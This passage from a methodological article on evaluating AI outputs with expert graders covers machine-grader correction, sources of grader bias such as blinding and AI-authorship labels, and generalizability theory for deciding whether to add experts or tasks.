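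A later version of the method avoids this by adjusting how much the machine's grades count. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the original method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and the adjustable version to a 2024 follow-up. In the example with 17 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.6. The machine's pass rate was 2 points higher on the large set than on the sample, so the estimate is the expert's 51% plus 0.6 × 2 points, or about 52%. The margin falls to 7.6 points. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) show that evaluators can often narrow the margin further by dividing the outputs into suitable groups and sampling from each.

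The 53% estimates the share of outputs this expert would pass if she graded them all, so it depends on how strict she is. None of these versions measures the share that deserve to pass. Suppose a stricter colleague would pass only 40 of the same 100 outputs. With the colleague's grades, the estimate would be 62% + (40% − 60%), or 42%, which is outside the first expert's range of 44.5% to 61.5%. That range accounts for chance in which outputs were sampled, but not for the choice of expert.

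The correction also applies only to the kind of outputs in the sample. If the expert picks suspicious-looking outputs, she will probably find more of the machine's mistakes than she would in a random sample, and the correction will be too large. A correction based on one model's outputs may also be wrong for another's, just as Gemini gave one research assistant much higher scores than Claude did but gave another hardly any higher. To compare two models, the evaluator needs a random sample from each.

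## Whether writing the task or knowing the source biases the grade

The result depends on the expert treating every output fairly, whether she grades the outputs herself, writes the answer key or corrects a machine grader. The patent attorney in the first example wrote her own ten tasks and knew which model had produced each answer. Her overall severity cancels out when she compares the two models, but grading one model's answers more leniently than the other's would bias the comparison.

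Four things could make her treat some answers differently from others:

| Cause | Which way it pushes the grade | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to her own solution | Up for answers that resemble it, down for answers that take another route | Which model is better, if the models take different routes |
| Expectations | Towards a named model's reputation, and usually down for AI in general | Which model is better (named models), or pass rates and comparisons with people (AI in general) |
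| A stake in the result | Towards whatever result benefits her | Any result she cares about |
| Order and fatigue | Up or down, depending on the grader | Which model is better, if one model's answers tend to come later |

Even an honest grader can be biased in this way. Suppose she would advise the client with the bicycle hinge to narrow the claim. Model X gives the same advice, while model Y recommends filing two applications, which is also sound. X's memo looks right to her, so she skims it, but she reads Y's closely to find out why it differs. If both memos contain a wrong date, she is more likely to catch the one in Y's.

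A stake in the result can work the same way. An attorney whose client pays her for tasks that models fail has a reason to keep looking for errors, while an employee of the company that made X may be inclined to stop early. The effects of fatigue are harder to predict, because a tired grader may overlook mistakes, as Schipper's falling standard suggests, or lose patience with long answers and mark them down.

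### Why a second grader may not reveal the bias

Suppose models X and Y each produce 100 answers, of which 45 clearly pass, 45 clearly fail and 10 are borderline. Two attorneys who don't know the source agree on all the clear cases and each grade the borderline ones essentially at random. Two attorneys who both expect X to be better pass all of X's borderline answers and fail all of Y's.

| | Neither attorney knows the source | Both expect X to be better |
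|---|---|---|
| X's pass rate | 50% | 55% |
| Y's pass rate | 50% | 45% |
| Agreement between the attorneys | 95% | 100% |

The shared expectation gives X a false lead of 10 points and makes the attorneys look more reliable. Pairing a biased attorney with one who doesn't know the source would help only if the evaluator compares their pass rates for each model. Their overall agreement would still be about 95%, but the biased attorney would pass about five more of X's answers than her colleague and about five fewer of Y's.

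Machine graders can share biases too. In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a Cambridge-led project, Claude, GPT and Gemini models marked 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. The models agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, but their combined mark fell in the same degree class as the official mark for only 35% to 63% of essays, depending on the university. Compared with the official marks, all three models marked the best essays too low and the worst too high. They also gave higher marks for features such as length and a wide vocabulary, which were almost unrelated to the human marks.

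### Evidence from medicine

In some clinical trials, one assessor knows which patients received the new treatment, while a blinded assessor, who doesn't know, judges the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), a meta-analysis led by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, compared their verdicts and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. The odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. If a treatment did nothing and half of all patients did badly, an exaggeration of that size would make it look as if only 39% of the treated patients did badly.

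In a typical trial, misclassifying only 3% of the patients was enough to produce this bias, and the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of assessments. Similarly, in the example with models X and Y, the attorneys' shared expectation changes about 5% of the verdicts, which is enough to shift the odds ratio between the models by 33%.

The average size of the bias is uncertain. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a 95% interval of 4% to 57% for the 36% figure. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later analyzed 66 trials with 9,451 patients in *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* and estimated the exaggeration at 29%. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies covering 83 trials with both blinded and unblinded assessment and got 14%. They call the overall effect of blinding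 modest.

Unblinded assessors also showed bias when they used rating scales, making treatments look better by an extra 0.23 standard deviations. If the attorney's memo scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the same bias would amount to about two points.

The bias seems to depend on how much judgement the assessor has to use. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no effect in four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes. By analogy, knowing the source should hardly affect whether the attorney thinks a memo gives the right date for an earlier patent, but it could easily affect whether she finds an argument about obviousness convincing.

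The bias may also depend on what assessors hope to find. According to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*, unblinded assessors mostly over-rated the patients who had received the treatment. But *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* examined 858 trials and found no difference in reported harms, even subjective ones, between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors. Assessors may hope that a treatment works but have no similar hope about its side effects. The evidence on harms is weaker, though, because it comes from comparing different trials rather than two assessments within the same trial.

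Salazar and colleagues found more exaggeration in industry-funded trials, which a financial stake would produce, but those trials may also have differed in other ways. All of these studies are about patients, so they show that knowing the source can bias expert judgement, but they don't measure how much it biases grades for AI outputs.

### What an AI label does

People may rate AI work lower because it is worse or because they know that AI made it. To separate the two, researchers have to put different labels on the same text. *Know Your Author* (2026) does this with short fiction and notes that much of the evidence for an "AI penalty" comes from comparing different works, some by people and some by AI.

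In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared passages by GPT-4 with translated passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and chose the one that better captured a literary style. They chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the passages were correctly labeled as AI or human. Swapping the labels raised that figure by 13.7 percentage points, to 61.5%.

Part of that may have been Queneau's reputation, because the human label included his name. The preference for the human label remained when the researchers later used "AI-authored" against "Human-authored", and even "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", but they ran these follow-ups only with language models as judges. In the original experiment, 13 models showed a larger bias as a group than the people did, so the labels are worth removing even when a model does the grading.

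The wording of the label also matters. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had language models review research papers with different statements about how the researchers had used AI. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, code or research made no significant difference. Every reviewer gave significantly lower ratings when the statement named an AI as the author, and three did so when it said that an AI agent had done the research. With the agent statement, the expected rating from one reviewer, Jev, fell for 144 of 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. Its most likely rating fell by only 0.11 points, so looking at that rating alone would have hidden much of the bias. Graders of AI outputs normally know that AI did all the work, which is closer to the statements that lowered ratings.

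A general bias against AI matters most when graders compare AI work with a person's. Graders in the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable came from the AI, so this bias could lower every model's automation rate without changing the models' ranking much. The experts in *GDPval* compared unlabelled work, which reduces this problem.

OpRaise offers some evidence on this question, but it is only qualitative. In nine focus groups, 25 staff and students struggled to tell essay feedback written by people from essay feedback written by AI. After learning which was which, they disagreed about which was better. Some preferred the longer, more detailed comments, while others found them off-putting. OpRaise doesn't report ratings from before and after the reveal, so it can't show that people's opinion of the AI feedback fell. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*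 (2025) can measure such a change, because readers rated a text's supposed author, learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, and then answered the same questions again. A weakness of this design is that readers can guess that the researchers expect their answers to change.

### The case for letting authors grade

The person who wrote a task usually knows best where people go wrong and which shortcuts don't work, and she may be the only available grader who has spent weeks on the problem. An outsider may accept a fluent answer that skips the hardest step, or reject an unusual one because it isn't in the answer key.

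Problem 2 in First Proof's second batch shows how expert and how involved a problem's author can be. The mathematician Richard Schwartz wrote it as a variant of a question he had already solved, about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band without passing through itself. He had worked on that question on and off for about four years, and proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He changed the kind of surface for First Proof so that AI systems couldn't just quote his theorem. They would have to find their own proof or understand his well enough to adapt it.

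Three of the four systems adapted Schwartz's proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that parts of ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA system's solution also reused his arguments and labels, and cited two older papers on the subject but not his. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, objected to the omission, writing that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not".

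His expertise was useful because the person who wrote a proof is the best placed to recognise a disguised version of it. He would also have known at once why the fourth system, Momus, was wrong to apply his original theorem directly to the new problem. But he was judging solutions that had used his own work without credit, which would make it hard for anyone to be detached.

The complaint was justified, and someone who hadn't written the task could also have made it. Both referees of ProofCouncil's solution noticed the missing attribution, and the editors thought it would probably have led a journal to reject a human submission immediately. The omission didn't affect the number of passes, but only because the editors had ruled that bad citations alone couldn't fail a solution.

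Schwartz also didn't seem to want every answer to look like his. Before the test, he wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. ProofCouncil's solution contained one construction, made of six triangles, that surprised and impressed the referees.

Referees recognised new approaches to other problems too. On problem 5, all three called ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless, although it took a different route from the human one and proved a stronger intermediate result. Problem 3 is less clear. Its authors saw their main contribution as connecting the problem to a famous conjecture, and the referees listed the lack of that connection as a weakness of ProofCouncil's solution. This could reflect attachment to the human solution, but the criticism was also fair, because the connection would have let ProofCouncil prove more cases. The referees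 still judged the solution novel.

Apart from Schwartz's case, the editors' summaries don't identify which referees had written the problems, so they can't show whether authors grade differently from outsiders. A direct test would have an author and several outside experts grade the same answers without knowing the source. Someone else would then sort the answers by whether they followed the author's route. The results might look like this:

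| | Answers that follow the author's route | Answers that take another route |
|---|---|---|
| Author's pass rate | 80% | 50% |
| Outside experts' pass rate | 75% | 65% |

When outside experts grade, answers that follow the task author's route pass 10 percentage points more often than other answers, perhaps because they really are better. When the author grades, the gap is 30 points. The extra 20 points could come from her attachment to her own route, but she may also be catching errors that the outside experts missed. To find out, the evaluator could ask her to name the error in each answer she failed and have the outside experts check it. If they confirm most of the errors, her grades are better than theirs.

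Task authors can also get their own solutions wrong, as some physicists in *TheoPhysEval* did, and may not think to check them when a model disagrees.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is blinding, which means hiding who or what produced each output. First Proof's referees saw animal names instead of system names, but the editors who decided the final verdicts knew which system was which. The editors had little opportunity to favour a system because the referees mostly agreed, but an evaluator can avoid doubts about favouritism by hiding the names from everyone until the verdicts are final.

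Removing names may not hide an output's source, because a model's style can reveal it. One First Proof referee called the phrase "it structurally mandates" especially unnatural, and another said a different solution was the closest to what an actual mathematician might write. A grader who uses a model every day may recognise phrases it often uses or how it lays out a memo. Evaluators can put every output into the same format and delete disclaimers, but they can't rewrite the prose without changing what they are grading.

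They can at least check whether the blinding worked by asking graders afterwards to guess the source of each output. With four models and ten outputs from each, random guessing would get about ten of 40 right. If the attorney gets 30 right, the blinding has largely failed, though that doesn't prove her grades are biased. A score between ten and 30 might only mean she guessed that the best answers came from the strongest model.

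Hiding the model's name also doesn't hide that an answer came from AI. First Proof's referees knew that every solution came from AI. Mixing in human answers makes the grader less sure which ones came from AI, and shows how the grader treats human work under the same conditions. A colleague has to write the human answers, because the attorney would recognise her own. They should also be about as long as the models' answers and vary in quality, or she will soon learn to spot them.

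Random order helps against fatigue, but chance can produce a lopsided order in a small study. If a coin toss decides which of two models the attorney reads first on each of ten tasks, one of the models will come first on at least eight tasks about one time in nine. It is safer to have each model come first on exactly five tasks and choose those tasks at random. Two graders should read the answers in different orders, since otherwise both may be tired when they reach the same answers.

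Two authors can also exchange tasks, so that each grades the answers to the other's task. This removes attachment to one's own solution, although two attorneys with the same training may still favour the same approach. It also doesn't remove the financial incentive if both earn more for tasks that models fail. Each author can still share her knowledge of the task by writing notes on the likely mistakes and acceptable alternatives before any model answers.

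Fixing the standard before anyone sees the outputs makes it harder for graders to invent a new requirement when a model they dislike does well. But the standard has to allow for valid answers that nobody foresaw. If such an answer requires changing the standard, the evaluator should record the reason and apply the new standard to every model's answers, as the Dutch word puzzle researchers did when they widened their key.

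A task's author shouldn't be the only person who chooses its graders. First Proof asked each problem's authors to suggest referees, and the editors also considered the authors' quick opinions when deciding whether a solution needed two referees or three. In a narrow field, the author may be the only person who knows who is qualified, but she may suggest people who work the way she does. Including at least one grader she didn't suggest would help, if the field is large enough to have one.

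First Proof handled financial interests more strictly. Problem authors had to agree not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026. The project also disclosed donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. It said company donations went towards creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee. The donations matter because OpenAI's ChatGPT was one of the four systems, and two of the others ran mainly on an OpenAI model. Disclosing them helps readers see where to look for bias but doesn't make graders less biased.

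If the grading wasn't blind, the evaluator may still be able to measure the bias afterward. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for missing blinding after a trial, but AI outputs don't change, so new graders can read them later without labels. Suppose the original attorney's pass rate was 12 percentage points higher than the blind graders' for X's answers, but only 2 points higher for Y's. The extra 10 points for X could come from the label or from her taste in memos. If they disappear when she regrades the answers without labels, after enough time to forget them, the label is the likelier cause.

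## Whether to pay for another expert or for more tasks

Suppose the patent attorney has graded her ten tasks and has money left to either write more tasks or hire a colleague to share the grading. Hiring a colleague usually helps more with estimating how good one model is, while writing more tasks usually helps more with telling which of two models is better.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a way to work out how much another expert or more tasks would help. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on educational and psychological measurement. They treat a score as a sample. For example, a model's average on 50 tasks graded by one attorney matters mainly as an estimate of its average on all such tasks graded by all qualified attorneys.

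The method has two steps. First, in a generalizability study, several graders score several models' answers to the same tasks, and software splits the variation in the scores into parts. Then, in a decision study, the evaluator uses those parts to predict how precise other designs would be.

| Source of variation | Example | Do more tasks reduce its effect? | Do more experts? | Does it affect a comparison of two models? |
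|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Some tasks are hard | Yes | No | No |
| Grader | One attorney is strict | No | Yes | No |
| Model and task | Model X is unusually good at trademark questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model and grader | One attorney likes X's style | No | Yes | Yes |
| Task and grader | One attorney is strict only about obviousness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Luck | X has a good run, or the attorney misreads a page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

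The last column applies when the same expert grades both models' answers to a task, so the expert's severity and the task's difficulty cancel out in the comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that adding tasks doesn't help if the problem is disagreement between graders, and the third column shows why.

### How good is one model?

All the inputs in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose experts score answers out of 100, and their average scores for the same work have a standard deviation of 8 points. Grades also vary from task to task, with a standard deviation of 20. If the experts divide the tasks equally and each task gets one grade, then

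variance of the average = 64 ÷ number of experts + 400 ÷ number of tasks

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the study's average and the average a huge panel would give on a huge set of tasks.

| Experts | Tasks | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 64 + 8 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 64 + 2 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 200 | 32 + 2 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 50 | 16 + 8 | 4.9 |

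Quadrupling the number of tasks one expert grades barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 8 after a million tasks. Four experts grading only 12 or 13 tasks each give a much smaller standard error, with a quarter of the total grading that quadrupling one expert's tasks requires.

An evaluator who overlooks differences between experts would calculate the standard error for one expert and 200 tasks as 20 ÷ √200, or 1.4. The published margin of error would be about 3 points when it should be 16, and no one could detect the mistake from the expert's grades. Messing (2026) measured this problem with machine graders in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications. The 1.4 is still correct for a narrower claim about how this particular expert would score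 the model on average.

Two experts who split 200 tasks spend no more time grading in total than one expert would. If both graded all 200, the hours would double, but the standard error would fall from 5.83 to 5.74 at best. It is still worth having both experts grade some tasks as a linking set. The split should be roughly equal, because the standard error would be 6.7 if one expert graded 160 of the 200 tasks.

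### Which of two models is better?

Now suppose the same expert grades both models' answers to each task, and the evaluator wants to know how far X leads Y. The lead varies between experts with a standard deviation of 3 points, because some like X's style more than others do, and between tasks with a standard deviation of 25. The 25 is higher than the 20 in the previous example because each lead combines the variation in two answers' scores.

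variance of the lead = 9 ÷ number of experts + 625 ÷ number of tasks

| Experts | Tasks | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 9 + 12.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 4.5 + 12.5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 9 + 3.1 | 3.5 |

The advice has reversed. Adding a second expert helps a little, but quadrupling the tasks helps more.

Adding tasks has a limit here too, since the standard error with one expert can never fall below 3. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit for machine graders using questions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. Reliability is the share of variation in the models' average scores that comes from real differences between the models. With MT-Bench's own grading instructions, two graders with 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75. One grader needed 77 questions to match that, and could not have reached 0.80 with any number of questions.

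Asking graders to choose between two outputs instead of scoring each raised the limit for one grader to 0.986, a larger gain than from anything else Anand tried. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the low end of its interval, 0.934, is well above 0.80. The order of the outputs biased the choices, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first. An evaluator should therefore consider changing the question, and balancing the order, before paying for more experts or tasks.

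### What the money buys

The designs in the last table don't cost the same. One expert with 200 tasks grades 400 answers, while two experts sharing 50 tasks grade only 100 between them. But each expert also takes time to recruit, brief and calibrate.

Suppose adding an expert costs as much as 20 tasks, where the cost of a task covers writing it and grading both models' answers. A budget worth 120 tasks could then pay for any of these designs:

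| Design | Standard error of one model's score | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 expert, 100 tasks | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 experts, 80 tasks | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 experts, 40 tasks | 5.1 | 4.2 |

Four experts are best for scoring one model and two are best for comparing models. In general, the most efficient number of tasks for each expert is

√(task variance ÷ expert variance × cost of an expert ÷ cost of a task)

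This gives about 11 tasks per expert for one model's score and 37 for the comparison. If experts were much harder to find and each cost as much as, say, 100 tasks, the figures would rise to 25 and 83.

### Research on tasks and grades per task

The best evidence from experts favours grading more tasks over grading each task twice. In the simulated translation studies by Riley and colleagues, rankings were consistently more stable when each document got one grade than when half as many documents got two.

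The simulated studies still divided the documents among six or seven translators, so they don't show that one is enough. Rankings of English–German systems were more stable when translators had equal shares, but rankings of English–Chinese systems were more stable when a few translators handled most of the documents. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training.

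A series of studies from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology seems to give the opposite advice. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that the usual one to five graders per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. The advice differs mostly because these studies measure something different.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated two models that predict how people will rate items such as social media posts. One model's ratings followed the same pattern as people's, and the other's had errors added. The researchers then checked which designs could reliably tell the models apart. When they compared the models' average errors, more ratings per post helped most, and with 1,000 posts they needed at least 25 ratings on each.

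When they instead counted how often each model came closer to the human average, adding posts helped most. Suppose one model is off by 0.10 on a post and the other by 0.12. Extra ratings of that post might change the first error to 0.11, but the same model is still closer, so the evaluator learns more from a new post.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found a similar split for categorical ratings. One or a few ratings per item usually worked best for checking whether a model matched the majority's answer. When the goal was to check whether it matched the whole spread of opinion, the best designs usually had far more than ten ratings per item. In one simulation of comments rated for toxicity, the best use of 1,000 ratings was to collect 120 for each of about eight comments. That may be enough to detect an artificial error, but eight comments are a very poor sample of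 what people write online.

These studies mostly concern crowds. In one dataset, 17,280 people rated comments, and in another, 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Numbers that large make sense for learning how opinion varies among the public. The studies don't show that grading a patent memo takes ten attorneys, although an evaluator would have to ask quite a few attorneys to learn how many of them require a memo to give next steps.

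The early studies in the series also treated every rating as coming from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by tracking who gave each rating, which raised the number of ratings needed for one measure on the toxicity data from 500 to 2,500. A strict person lowers every rating they give, so 500 ratings from a few people contain less information than 500 from different people. This problem is much worse when one or two experts do all the grading.

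*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that labelling more items is better than labelling the same ones again, given a large enough budget and certain assumptions about comparing two models.

### Why two experts can't supply the inputs

All of this arithmetic depends on how much experts differ, which an evaluator can barely estimate from two experts. Suppose their averages on the same tasks are 11.3 points apart. The estimated standard deviation between experts is 11.3 ÷ √2, or 8, but it comes from a single difference. The table shows how uncertain an estimate of 8 would be with different numbers of experts, even if each had graded enough tasks to measure their average exactly. It assumes severity is normally distributed.

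| Experts | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 to 255 |
| 4 | 4.5 to 30 |
| 10 | 5.5 to 15 |

A standard deviation of 255 is impossible on a 100-point scale, so two experts provide no useful upper limit. Grading more tasks would measure the gap between these two experts more precisely, but wouldn't show how far apart the next two would be. Two experts can also look interchangeable by chance. If the true standard deviation is 8, the average scores of two randomly chosen experts will be within two points of each other about one time in seven.

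*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) has this weakness. It estimated the sources of variation from 30 test-takers, two human graders and seven AI graders, then used the results to predict the reliability of other designs. Its estimate of how much human graders differ in severity rests on only two people. Its estimate of how much they disagree about individual test-takers is more reliable because each of the 30 provides another comparison, though always between the same two graders. Likewise, having two experts grade 15 models reveals more about favouritism than about severity.

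### Borrowing estimates

The best way to decide is to run a small pilot in which several experts grade the same outputs. Messing recommends pilots for machine graders and shows that the answer can vary greatly between tests. In a safety test, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, so extra graders would have helped far more than extra questions. In MMLU, which is graded with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so it needed more questions.

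An evaluator who can't afford a pilot can borrow estimates from similar studies. The studies of chatbot responses give a rough range for severity. The standard deviation of the graders' averages was about 6% of the scale for the four psychology students. For the three psychiatrists, it was about 7% for correctness and 23% for boundaries. These figures also come from very few people, so it makes sense to try several values, such as 5, 8 and 20 points.

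The conclusion about scoring one model holds across that range. Four experts with 50 tasks have a smaller standard error than one expert with 200 unless the standard deviation between experts is below 2.8 points. The size of the four experts' standard error is far less certain and could be anywhere from 3.8 to 10.4 points.

For comparisons between models, Anand offers a figure based on experts' grades of summaries from 16 systems. The variance from experts favouring particular systems was 0.34 times the variance in true quality between the systems. For crowd workers the ratio was 0.67. If the true scores of the models under test have a standard deviation of 5 points, a ratio of 0.34 means that experts would disagree about the lead between two models by about 4.1 points, instead of the 3 assumed earlier. The figure comes from three experts and one quality of one kind of text, so it too needs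 a range:

| Disagreement about the lead (standard deviation) | 1 expert, 50 tasks | 2 experts, 50 tasks | 1 expert, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 points | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 points | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 8 points | 8.7 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

Above about 4.3 points, adding a second expert helps more than quadrupling the number of tasks. The advice to pay for more tasks for a comparison is therefore weaker than the advice to pay for more experts for a score, and it shouldn't be used when experts are likely to have strong, differing tastes.

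The Bayesian models that Dubois and colleagues use can combine a borrowed range with the study's own grades. With two experts, the result will depend heavily on the range, so the evaluator should publish results for both a low and a high value.

### What one, two or four experts can claim

Suppose an evaluator wants to test two models, and each expert has time to grade 200 answers. A single expert can grade both models on 90 tasks, then regrade 20 of the answers. With more experts, all of them grade the same 20 tasks to link their standards and divide the rest.

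The final table uses the original illustrative inputs and counts each task as if it had one grade. It also assumes enough tasks exist. If there were only 90 tasks, four experts could still measure a score to within 9 points and detect a lead of 6. Machine grades could let any of these budgets cover more tasks, but they wouldn't replace the missing experts.

Higher precision also doesn't make a score valid. When Anand went from one machine grader and 10 summaries to nine graders and 50 summaries, reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

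| Budget | Tasks | 95% margin for one model's score | Lead needed to say which model is better | What the study can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 expert | 90 | ±16 points | 8 points | How this expert scores each model (±4 points), how consistent she is, and which model is better if the lead is large. It can't show how strict she is. |
| 2 experts | 180, with 20 shared | ±11 points | 6 points | Which model is better if the lead is moderate, and whether these two experts have very different standards. It can't show how much experts in general differ. |
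| 4 experts | 340, with 20 shared | ±8 points | 4 points | A rough score for each model, which model is better if the lead is fairly small, and a first estimate of how much experts differ. |
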